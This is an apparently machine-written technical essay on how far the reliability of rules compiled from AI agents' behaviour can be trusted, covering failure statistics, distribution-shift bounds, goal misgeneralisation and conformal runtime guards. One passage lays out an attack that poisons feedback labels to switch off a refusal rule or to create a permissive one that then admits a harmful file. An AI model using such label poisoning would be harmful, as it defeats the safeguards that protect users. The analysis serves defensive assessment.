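Failures often come in clusters. If a playbook mishandles one type of router, it may work for weeks and then fail on every device affected by the same outage. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this. Let x be the overall failure rate and λ the probability that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean runs is then

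(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the runs are independent and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. A rule that fails 10% of the time then has a 0.5% chance of fifty clean runs. If λ is 0.9, that chance rises to 52%, because failures come in bursts of ten on average, separated by about ninety good runs, and fifty runs can easily miss them. Of the 100 bad candidates in the earlier example, about 52 would pass the fifty-run test instead of one or none.

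In the extreme case where λ is 1, the first run determines all the others. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing would then pass any number of tests with probability 99.99%, so tests after the first would add no evidence.

Salako and Zhao also calculated how confident an assessor should be after allowing a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. They used the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Confidence first rose as the system passed more tests without failing, then fell towards zero. The fall makes sense because a system with even a small failure rate should eventually fail an independent test. If it never does, the tests may be too easy, or the software that judges them may be missing failures. Although this is a worst case, it is a reason to check the tests before adding more when a system has a very long record without failures.

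An operator can reduce the problem by counting distinct situations instead of runs. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that a repair that worked on one machine may not suit another, so ten successes on one machine are weak evidence about the rest. Jaber and Jaber's stream of 300 support tickets contained only 56 distinct texts, and a deterministic rule gives the same answer whenever a text repeats. If a rule handled all 300 tickets correctly, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 1.0% on its error rate. For new texts, the tickets count as at most 56 observations, which raises the bound to at least 5.2%.

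### Failures too rare to find by testing

Salako and Zhao's main example is a protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One of its subsystems was allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent tests without a failure. That is feasible if a simulator can generate the tests, but showing a much lower failure rate would take too many tests to be practical.

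Butler and Finelli gave the classic version of this argument in their 1993 paper on life-critical software. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once. If the developers change the software after finding a fault, they can't simply carry over the hours from the old version.

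*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for Britain's Ministry of Defence, concludes that measuring failure rates does not suit all software but helps manage risk where it does. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) argues for testing even where a proof exists, because only tests can check whether our understanding of the real world is right.

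Counting failures also ignores how much damage each one does. Suppose one playbook wastes a dollar in one run out of 100, and another causes $10 million of damage in one run out of 100,000. The first costs a cent per run on average and the second costs $100. A fifty-run test would still favour the second, because it has a 99.95% chance of finishing all fifty runs without a failure, compared with 61% for the first.

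Stricter thresholds help only up to a point. VEPA lets operators set separate limits for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them. If an operator required a 95% probability that a permissive rule's error rate is below 1%, the rule would need 298 clean examples instead of 13. Even 298 clean examples would provide almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs. For such failures, the operator has to limit what the rule can do, for example by promoting it only for reversible actions or by proving that it can never issue a particular command.

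### When to take authority away

Malik's system demotes a playbook after an execution failure, a safety violation or a failed acceptance test. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, so a deterministic playbook could no longer parse it. The system moved the playbook back to the hybrid stage, where an LLM could interpret the new format. The system promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

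Automatic demotion works only for mistakes that someone or something detects. That failure was easy to detect because the parser stopped working. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the parser might have kept running with the wrong values. The acceptance tests might have missed this too, since they came from traces in the old format.

When the mail agent's rule makes a mistake, a wrong refusal is also harder to notice than a wrong approval. A leak from a wrongly allowed message may come to light later, but a wrong refusal is recorded only if somebody complains, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the message had been sent. A person could review a random sample of refusals to provide some of the missing evidence.

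Demoting a rule after a single failure is fast, but it also removes useful rules. A rule that fails 1% of the time lasts only 100 runs on average, even if the operator considers that failure rate acceptable.

VEPA's test requires more disagreements to demote a rule, sometimes too many. A rule with 13 to 31 supporting examples and no disagreements loses its authority at the first disagreement. A rule with 100 supporting examples loses it at the fifth, and one with 1,000 can keep it through about fifty. If circumstances change and the rule with 1,000 examples starts making only mistakes, it could make about fifty labelled mistakes before the test stops it. If half of all decisions are labelled, that means about 100 wrong decisions, unless the LLM rewrites or deletes the rule first. Counting only the latest 100 labels would stop the rule at the fifth mistake, however long its record, but would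 give a less precise estimate when nothing has changed.

Repeated repairs can also be evidence for demoting a rule. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system for web tasks that stores each workflow as a mixture of code and written instructions. If the code for one step has needed a certain number of repairs, the system reviews whether to return that step to written instructions, even if every repair worked. A step that keeps breaking takes more work to maintain and will probably break again.

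El Hattami and colleagues choose the threshold by replaying past decisions and measuring how often each candidate would have let through a harmful change. A group with few past cases may contain no harmful changes by luck, so they use an upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate. With no harmful changes in five cases, this limit is still about 35% at 95% confidence. They acknowledge that the calculation does not guarantee safety in use, partly because they pick the threshold after trying many.

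### Wrong and malicious feedback

All these methods assume that the labels are mostly right. Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA with 10% of the labels flipped at random. Its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the best filter that uses natural-language memory.

This result leaves out an important cost. If a rule's true error rate is q, the flipped labels will disagree with it at a rate of

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

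Even a perfect rule would therefore disagree with 10% of its labels, twice VEPA's limit. With enough feedback, the evidence test would remove it. The rules that stay active would tend to be those with few labels and, by chance, few disagreements. Since the F1 score covers only events decided by active rules, it doesn't show how many good rules the noise kept out. An operator who knows how often labels are wrong can adjust the limit to correct for it. Here, a rule with a true error rate of 5% would disagree with 14% of its labels, so the limit should be 14% instead of 5%.

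An attacker would choose which labels to flip. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels, all on examples of prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in material the agent reads. VEPA still scored 0.83, and the best competitor scored 0.81. But VEPA's score is an average over many kinds of events, and an attacker may need to change only one rule.

At these thresholds, an attacker needs only one false label to switch off a refusal rule that has just become active. Activating a permissive rule might take only 13 favourable labels, and these could even be true. For example, the attacker could send 13 harmless files of a certain kind, wait for a rule that allows such files, and then send a harmful one that the rule's vocabulary can't distinguish from them.

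Requiring more labels helps little if one person can supply them all. A better defence is to record who provided each label and require support from several independent people before promoting or demoting a rule. Zep's service, for example, records who provided each verdict on an agent run.

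## Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a company records an agent that handles expense claims. Every claim in the traces is for $10 or less, and the agent accepted all of them. With x as the amount in dollars, two candidate rules fit the record perfectly:

- accept if x is below 12
- accept if x is below 1,000

The rules agree on every claim up to $10, so a million more claims of that size would not distinguish them. They disagree on a claim for $500. An analyst might prefer the lower limit because it is more cautious, or the higher one because companies tend to choose round numbers. Either preference is an assumption about the company that the traces don't support. A lower limit also isn't always more cautious, since wrongly refusing would be the worse mistake if "accept" meant passing an alarm on to the fire brigade.

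Compiler rules don't have this problem because the language definition specifies the right answer for every input. For most learned patterns, nobody has such a definition, so it is unclear how far evidence from one set of inputs applies to another.

### When use resembles training

Learning theory gives a guarantee if the inputs in use come from the training distribution. The usual form is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, give this version for rules with two possible answers:

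R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (4/m) × (d × ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the rule, and R(h) is its true error rate, the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from the training distribution.
- R̂(h) is its error rate on the training examples.
- m is the number of training examples, which must be independent.
- d is the VC dimension of the set of rules the learner can choose from. It is the largest number of inputs to which those rules can give every possible combination of answers.
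- δ is the accepted probability that the sample is misleading and the bound fails.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

For rules of the form "accept if x is below some limit", d is 1, because a limit can be set to accept or refuse any single amount, but no limit accepts the larger of two amounts and refuses the smaller. With no training errors and δ = 5%, the true error rate is at most 7.8% after 10,000 examples and at most 0.9% after a million. The bound holds for every rule in the set at once, so the learner may choose a rule after seeing the data, but this requires many more examples than testing a rule chosen in advance.

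A PAC-Bayes bound also takes account of which rules seemed plausible beforehand. The analyst gives each rule a probability before seeing the data (the prior, π) and another afterwards (the posterior, ρ). One common version is

R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

R(ρ) and R̂(ρ) are the average true and training error rates of a rule picked at random according to ρ. KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior ρ has moved from the prior π. If the analyst chooses a single rule whose prior probability was p, the divergence equals ln(1/p).

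Suppose the analyst's prior gives the $12 limit a probability of 1 in 10 and the $1,000 limit 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 examples, no errors and δ = 5%, the bounds are 2.3% for the $12 limit and 2.8% for the $1,000 limit. If the two prior probabilities were swapped, the $1,000 limit would have the tighter bound. Both bounds apply only to claims like those in the traces, on which the two rules behave identically.

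### Bounds when the inputs change

Let P be the training distribution over pairs of an input and its correct answer, and Q the distribution of such pairs in use. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A wrong answer is one such event, so

error in use ≤ error in training + TV(P, Q).

A rule with a 1% error rate in training therefore has at most 6% in use if the distance is 0.05.

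Another bound uses the density ratio. If no pair is more than B times as likely in use as in training, then

error in use ≤ B × error in training,

because every possible mistake becomes at most B times as likely. With B = 20, an error rate of 1% can grow to 20%.

The mail rule from the first section shows that both bounds can be exact. Suppose its only mistake is refusing messages to outside auditors. These make up 1% of messages in training and 20% in January, while the other messages keep their relative frequencies. Then B is 20 and the distance is 0.19, so both bounds give 20%, which is the actual error rate in January.

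Now suppose the training data contained no messages to auditors. The training error is 0, but B is infinite, so the density ratio gives no bound. The distance is 0.20, so the other bound is still 20%, which is the error rate if every message to auditors gets a wrong answer. If every expense claim in use is above $10, the distance is 1 and that bound is 100%.

An operator would also need to know the distance before deployment, when no inputs from use exist yet. Even a sample of them may not be enough because, as Redko and colleagues note, nobody can estimate this distance from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of very precise sensor readings may have no value in common even if they come from the same distribution, and samples from two distributions that never overlap would also have none in common.

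Learning theorists avoid this difficulty by comparing only events that matter to the rules under consideration, namely the sets of inputs on which two of those rules disagree. For rules with a single limit, these sets are intervals, such as the amounts from 12 up to 1,000. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities of any such set in training and in use. The bound becomes

error in use ≤ error in training + D + λ.

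An analyst can estimate D from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two groups of inputs apart. If the best classifier of the right type does no better than chance, D is small. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the set can achieve. Estimating λ requires correct answers for inputs met in use. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version that makes the same division, with one term for the total variation distance between the two groups of inputs and another for the average change in the correct answers.

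### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined what a learner can do with labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from use. They considered three assumptions:

- *Similar inputs:* D is small.
- *A shared rule:* some rule in the set has a low error rate both in training and in use, so λ is small.
- *Covariate shift:* every input has the same correct answer in training and in use, and only the frequencies of the inputs change.

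The last bound shows that similar inputs and a shared rule are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition can be replaced by assuming covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. If either condition is missing, any learning method will, in some cases, have at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half the inputs. More data of the same kind does not help.

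The expense claims show what happens when the training data has no similar inputs. Suppose all claims in use are between $12 and $999, and the company's true limit is either $12 or $1,000. Even though the correct answer for each amount never changes and one rule is right for every amount, any answer the learner gives for a claim in this range, such as $500, is right under one limit and wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two limits add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Unlabelled $500 claims show that people make such claims, but not which limit is correct.

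Similarity between the training inputs and the inputs in use doesn't help if the learner can't choose a rule that works for both. Suppose the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all with the answer "refuse", and the inputs in use are the even numbers from 2 to 1,000, all with the answer "accept". Every interval contains almost the same share of each group, so D is only 0.002, and the correct answer for each number stays the same. A learner restricted to a single limit will refuse everything because that fits the training data perfectly, and it will then be wrong on every input in use.

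One popular remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs in use. Ben David and colleagues showed that this can help greatly in one task and do great damage in another, even though the learner sees the same data in both. Redko and colleagues describe an example that works roughly as follows. Training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the correct answer is "accept" below 70, "refuse" from 70 to 90, and "accept" above 90. The best rule with a single limit accepts below 70 and refuses everything else, which is wrong for 10% of training inputs. All inputs in use are above 90, so this rule is always wrong, while reweighting produces a rule that is always right. But if the correct answer above 90 has since changed to "refuse", which only labels from use would reveal, the original rule is always right and the reweighted rule always wrong.

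A learner may need a great deal of data even under strong assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) considered a learner that chooses between accepting everything and refusing everything, knowing that one of these is perfect in use. They assumed that no input is more than twice as likely in use as in training, and that the correct answers don't change. If half the possible inputs should be accepted, half should be refused, and only one of these halves ever occurs in use, a learner without labels from use can find out which half it is only by seeing the same input in both the labelled training sample and the unlabelled sample from use.

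With N possible inputs, keeping the error rate to at most ε and the probability of failure to at most δ requires at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N) inputs across the two samples. For twelve fields of ten values each and ε = δ = 10%, that is about 775,000 inputs. A single labelled example from deployment would settle the question, so a few such examples with reliable labels can be more useful to an operator than a very large set of old traces.

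### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning produces the same ambiguity as the two expense limits. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but often missed the coin. Collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so training could not favour one goal over the other.

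*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any learned system. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if, in a new setting, it keeps the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. "Goal" here describes the system's behaviour and implies nothing about what the network represents internally. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this happens only if training was too uniform or contained a substitute for the intended goal that stops matching that goal once the system is in use.

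*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent. Better predictions of what each action will do should reduce incompetence. But if the system judges outcomes by the wrong standard, they can help it reach the wrong outcome more efficiently. The 2021 paper suggests that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because it can reach states that the clumsy one can't.

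A proof about capabilities doesn't rule this out. An agent proven never to fall into a pit on any level could still miss every coin that isn't at the end. A monitor for clumsy behaviour would not flag it. Extracting a rule may help, because a reviewer can read "move right until the level ends" and object that it leaves out the coin. Parity alone would not reveal the problem, since the extracted rule could have 100% parity with the network on the training levels.

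### Assumptions that extend a guarantee

Guarantees beyond the training data require knowledge from outside it, and known physics is often the best source. Suppose x is a load in kilograms and the rule decides whether a shelf may carry it. If an engineer calculates from the strength of the steel that the shelf holds 500 kg, the limit of 1,000 is dangerous and the limit of 12 is needlessly strict, even if nobody has ever put more than 10 kg on the shelf. The calculation assumes that the shelf has the dimensions in the drawing and hasn't rusted.

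Symmetry can also replace data. If the physics of an encounter between two aircraft is the same when mirrored, evidence about traffic on the left applies to traffic on the right, with the turns reversed. The correct manoeuvre may still differ, because the rules of the air usually require a pilot to give way to an aircraft converging from the right. An engineer who relies on symmetry has to check that it holds for the specification as well as for the physics.

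Causal invariance means that the relation between a cause and its effect stays the same when other circumstances change. In the mail traces, refusals might correlate with large attachments because confidential files happen to be large. In a department with small confidential files, that correlation would disappear, but the link between confidentiality and refusal would remain. Comparing several departments can therefore rule out some accidental patterns, but not one that holds in every department studied and fails in the next.

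An operator may instead assume that the shift is bounded. Suppose a rule is wrong on 1% of internal messages, 4% of messages to suppliers and 10% of messages to auditors. If each group's error rate stays the same, the overall error rate is at most 10%, however the mix of these groups changes. The bound doesn't cover a group that was absent from the data.

Smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs have the same answer, can provide a guarantee even without any data from use, but the guarantee requires a very large number of training examples. Redko and colleagues give a bound for a learner that copies the answer of the nearest training example. Suppose every input quantity runs from 0 to 1, inputs with opposite answers are at least 0.1 apart, correct answers don't change, and no region is more than twice as likely in use as in training. To give a 90% chance that the error rate is at most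 10%, the bound requires 64 million examples with one input quantity and about 1.4 trillion with two. Fewer may be enough in practice, but this rapid growth with the number of input quantities explains why the approach gives little assurance for images.

### Verifying against a learned model of the shift

Nobody has a simple formula for what fog does to a photograph. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore train a second network, a generator, to imitate such changes. It receives an image x and a list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of the image, with more or less fog depending on z. The specification is

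for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) = the correct label.

In this formula, f is the classifier, G is the generator, ‖z‖ is the size of z, and δ is the size of the shift, not a probability of failure. Two other networks, μ and σ, give the typical change for image x and how much that change varies. Wu and colleagues join the generator and classifier into a single network with input z and verify that.

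The generator's last layer makes this difficult because it contains an S-shaped curve for every output value, 784 of them for an image of a handwritten digit. As with ReLU units, the verifier first encloses each curve between two straight lines. If it finds a counterexample that the real network cannot produce, it adds a bent line that excludes it and tries again. The verifier therefore doesn't have to describe every curve in detail at the start.

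The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes each.

| Images and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Small photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Images without a certificate may still be safe. The rows are hard to compare because the same δ can represent different amounts of change for different images or generators.

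Wu and colleagues then compared training methods on slanted digits, using 500 correctly classified images for each method. At δ = 0.1, they certified 62.4% of the images after ordinary training and 86.6% after training with examples of the expected shift. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for patterns that hold across several training environments, reached 37.0%, although at δ = 0.05 it did better than ordinary training, with 91.4% against 73.2%. These results cover one shift on one set of digits, so they are weak evidence about causal invariance in general, but they suggest that knowing which shift to expect helps.

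Each certificate covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen limit. It does not prove that real fog looks like the generator's fog, which is a statistical question, and a certificate based on fog gives no assurance about snow. Earlier theory suggests that such generators come close to the real shift under favourable conditions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not hold. They want people to inspect the generated images and counterexamples, since a failed proof may expose a fault in the generator instead of the classifier. They also note that the method works only for fairly small classifiers and that collecting examples of a new shift can be expensive.

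The slanted digits later became a test problem for other verifiers, as *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work still depends on assumptions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the extra error under shift, calculated from a measure of the shift and the model's parameters. The limit holds under conditions on the model's regularity and complexity, and the paper also describes situations in which no certificate is possible. The limit has the same form as the older bounds, so its practical value depends on whether a user can measure the shift and check those conditions.

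*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies data such as market prices, which alternate between regimes. Nobody knows which regime will come next, so a valid certificate has to cover the least favourable future consistent with the data. It can therefore be very pessimistic even if the future resembles the past and no extra error occurs. A penalty for shift calculated from training data alone showed a correlation of 0.716 in synthetic data but only 0.084 in real data, where the uncertainty range included zero. Synthetic data usually satisfy a method's assumptions, so good results on them are weak evidence that a certificate will be useful elsewhere.

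*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) starts from the idea that a shift doesn't matter to an observer who can't detect it. The method trains a model on data that already contain mild shifts, and rewards it for representing the data in a way that hides those shifts from a statistical detector. This discourages the model from relying on features that change over time. The method can handle accidental patterns that later strengthen or reverse, but only if the training data contain some sign of the change, because otherwise the detector has nothing to detect.

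Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, lets the learner withhold a guarantee. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) develops this approach further. The learner compares its training data with unlabelled inputs from deployment and may reject the task if it can't certify that its rule will transfer. For the expense rule, the learner could reject a batch of claims above $10 instead of choosing between the two limits. It can't detect from unlabelled inputs that the correct answers have changed, so any certificate has to include an assumption about those answers.

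*Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies how often systems that answer only some requests are right when they do answer. The certification assumes that requests in use resemble those in the certification data. In one experiment that violated this assumption, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

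A change in the correct answers was harder to repair, because reweighting can't help when the requests look the same as before. With a 5% shift of this kind, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half as many requests as before. With a 10% shift, recalibration made it stop answering altogether. Monitoring was also slow. It detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, so users could receive many wrong answers before anyone noticed. Novelty detection and conformal prediction, which adds a calibrated measure of uncertainty to each answer, can make a guard refuse some unfamiliar inputs immediately, but neither can detect that the correct answer to a familiar request has changed without new labels.

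## Runtime guards and fallback

The guard scores how much each new input differs from the recorded examples. If the score is at or below a threshold, the rule answers. Otherwise, the fallback decides. Raising the threshold sends fewer inputs to the fallback, but it also lets the rule answer some that are unlike any recorded example.

Some systems call the fallback only when something visibly breaks. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) describes SkillCache, which compiles parts of an agent's work into programs. SkillCache returns a step to the model if its program reports an error twice, runs out of time or fails to return a declared output. This happened in 11 of 481 runs. A program that returns a wrong value in the right format does not trigger the fallback, so we can infer little from this figure about how often the programs were wrong.

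### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a rough score into a decision with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal calibration. For a guard it works like this:

1. Choose a score that is higher for more unusual inputs.
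2. Take n familiar examples that played no part in building the score, and calculate their scores.
3. Choose α, the share of familiar inputs that the guard may wrongly refuse.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

Suppose nine support tickets have the scores 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50 and 0.72. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.72. With α = 0.4, it is the score in position 6, which is 0.35. A new ticket that scores 0.45 passes the first guard but not the second. A higher α therefore makes the guard stricter. This is easy to get backwards because a small α usually means more caution in statistics, while here it means the guard refuses fewer tickets.

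The guarantee requires the new ticket to be exchangeable with the nine old ones, meaning that every order of the ten tickets is equally likely. The new ticket's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it exceeds the highest old score with probability 1/10 and the sixth lowest with probability 4/10. Ties can only make refusals rarer. The probability that the guard refuses a familiar input is therefore at most α, however crude the score is.

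Very small samples make the threshold useless. With eight scores and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the guard has to accept everything. This matters in practice because AUTO, a system that compiles an agent's behaviour into programs, produced its first program in one experiment after only eight distinct inputs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. In the example with α = 0.1, the guard refuses more than 20% of familiar tickets if all nine calibration scores come from the lowest 80% of familiar scores, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this is unsatisfactory for a company with only one calibration sample. They construct a version of the guarantee that holds for at least a chosen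 share of samples.

With 22 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the ordinary method sets the threshold at the 21st lowest score. If the guard uses the highest score instead, the false refusal rate exceeds 10% for only about 10% of calibration samples (0.9²²), but the guard also accepts more unfamiliar inputs. More calibration data helps, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples. With that many, a guard with α = 0.1 typically refuses between 8% and 12% of familiar inputs.

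### How many unfamiliar inputs get through

The calculation does not use unfamiliar inputs, so α does not limit how many of them the guard admits. A guard that refused one ticket in ten at random would meet the guarantee for α = 0.1 while admitting 90% of unfamiliar tickets.

Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a detector of toxic comments on harmless ones, setting the limit on false alarms, α, to 10%. It flagged 70% of the toxic comments. The theorem guarantees the 10% limit but not the 70%, which was measured on one dataset and could be much lower for a new kind of abuse.

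A refusal doesn't prove that an input is unfamiliar either. According to *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the input may be a rare example from the training distribution, or the training examples may not have been independent draws from one distribution.

Even the limit on false alarms can fail in a new setting. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that checks robots for signs of failure and is calibrated on successful runs. The limit holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which cannot include runs of an unseen task. A robot that performs a new task successfully may therefore trigger false alarms at a rate far above α.

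An engineer needs examples of failures to limit how many a monitor misses. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates a monitor to trigger with high probability when a control system's perception fails. The method requires recorded runs with known true states, drawn from the same distribution as future runs. That distribution depends on both the controller and the surroundings, so changing the controller can invalidate the calibration.

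Selective classification directly limits the share of given answers that are wrong. The operator chooses a threshold so that, with high confidence, this share is at most α. This requires calibration examples labelled with the correct answers. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong takes at least 29 examples that pass the guard, and 29 is enough only if the rule answers all of them correctly. This guarantee, too, applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

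### AUTO's recorder, replay gate and guard

AUTO records every model call, tool call and decision that an agent makes. It counts a step as deterministic if the same input has occurred at least twice, always with the same output and no errors. By this measure, 87.1% of 560 recorded steps were deterministic. Three of the four task types reached 100%, and the inbox agent from the first section accounted for all the variation. The total therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, which Jaber and Jaber chose.

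A candidate program must then pass the replay gate by reproducing the recorded answers, either exactly or at a rate set in advance. If AUTO can't measure a required property, it treats the result as inconclusive and blocks the program, as it would after a failure. The gate rejected a program for the inbox agent's priority ratings because the agent had given conflicting ratings for three inputs. It also rejected a summariser that matched 17 of 40 recorded summaries, below the required 80%. During extraction, an LLM proposed a program that returned the same output for every input, and a recorded counterexample showed that it was wrong.

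Passing the gate is weaker evidence about new inputs. Jaber and Jaber extracted one program using 30 of 40 inputs and held back the other 10. The program matched 36 of the 40 answers, exactly the required 90%. If it matched the answers for all 30 inputs it had learned from, it matched only 6 of the 10 new ones.

Programs that pass run in a sandbox that blocks any tool they have not declared. AUTO's guard compares short fragments of each new text with fragments of the recorded texts. It sets its threshold by scoring each recorded text against the others. Split calibration sets the threshold on separate examples, so its exact guarantee does not automatically apply to AUTO's guard. When the guard rejects an input, the fallback produces the answer and AUTO records it. After eight new distinct inputs, AUTO tries to compile a better program.

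### Three runs on a changing stream

Jaber and Jaber tested the whole loop on the stream of 300 support tickets, in which new categories appear at three scheduled points. They ran it with two values of α, using either a general model or the original agent with its own instructions as the fallback.

| α | Fallback | Tickets answered by compiled programs | Those answers that differed from the intended label | Total cost |
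|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | General model | 272 | 48.9% | 0.78 cents |
| 0.4 | General model | 194 | 28.4% | 3.34 cents |
| 0.4 | The original agent | 253 | 53.8% | 0.28 cents |

In the first run, the loose guard let an outdated program answer most of the new kinds of ticket. The program labelled security problems as bugs 32 times. Nothing crashed, and an operator who watched only costs and error messages would have thought the system was working well.

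Raising α to 0.4 lowered the threshold, so more tickets went to the fallback and fewer compiled answers were wrong. But the general model used labels outside the permitted list, so the gate rejected three attempts to compile new programs, and AUTO kept incurring model charges for the same kinds of ticket. The run cost almost twice the 1.77 cents that Jaber and Jaber calculated for sending every ticket to the original agent.

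With the original agent as the fallback, all three compiled programs passed the gate and the cost fell sharply. In this run, described in the first section, the programs matched the agent on 96.9% of inputs it had already answered but, like the agent, used only three of the six categories. It was the cheapest run and also the least accurate against the intended labels, even though every program had passed its checks. The 96.9% figure also covers only about half of the compiled answers. The other 125 were for tickets that AUTO had never recorded, so there was no agent answer to compare them with.

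Jaber and Jaber conclude that calibration and a faithful fallback determine whether the program's answers stay correct. The third run supports this only if "correct" means matching what the agent would have said. The agent's limits probably explain part of the 48.9% as well. The gate accepted only the agent's vocabulary, so a program that passed it couldn't have named a new category. When an input belongs to a new category, a stricter guard helps by keeping the program from answering.

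The last shift is the most worrying because it did not show up in the cost figures. It introduced fraud tickets, which use much of the same language as billing tickets. The guard admitted most of them, so AUTO never collected enough new inputs to compile another program. Costs stayed low, just as they would have if the system had learned the new category.

In a separate test, the ticket-sorting guard admitted two of five texts chosen to be unfamiliar, and three of five when it compared fragments in a different way. A guard for a different task admitted none of five, but by the calculation used earlier for clean records, that result is consistent with a guard that admits up to 45% of such texts.

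This company preprint uses small, artificial datasets, and all its recorded agents used the same model. It shows convincingly that a guard can fail unnoticed, but its percentages don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

### When a guard can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

A better measure of similarity might have caught the fraud tickets, but any single score can miss some changes in the input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some shifts leave the distribution of a given score unchanged. For example, a guard that scores emails only by length can't detect a change in topic that leaves their lengths the same, so it will refuse the new emails as often as the old ones.

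*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In the mail agent's records, a confidential message to an auditor looks the same as one to any other outsider, so a guard whose only input is the record can't reject one and accept the other.

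Even without the overlap, a guard may be unable to learn which inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose its training data contains 1,000 expense claims between $0 and $100. Every amount in that range may be familiar, or only the recorded amounts and their closest neighbours may be, with unfamiliar claims in the gaps. The data fits both possibilities, but the guard should accept a claim in a gap under the first and reject it under the second. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this kind of ambiguity can make every learning method fail, even one with no limit on how much data it can use.

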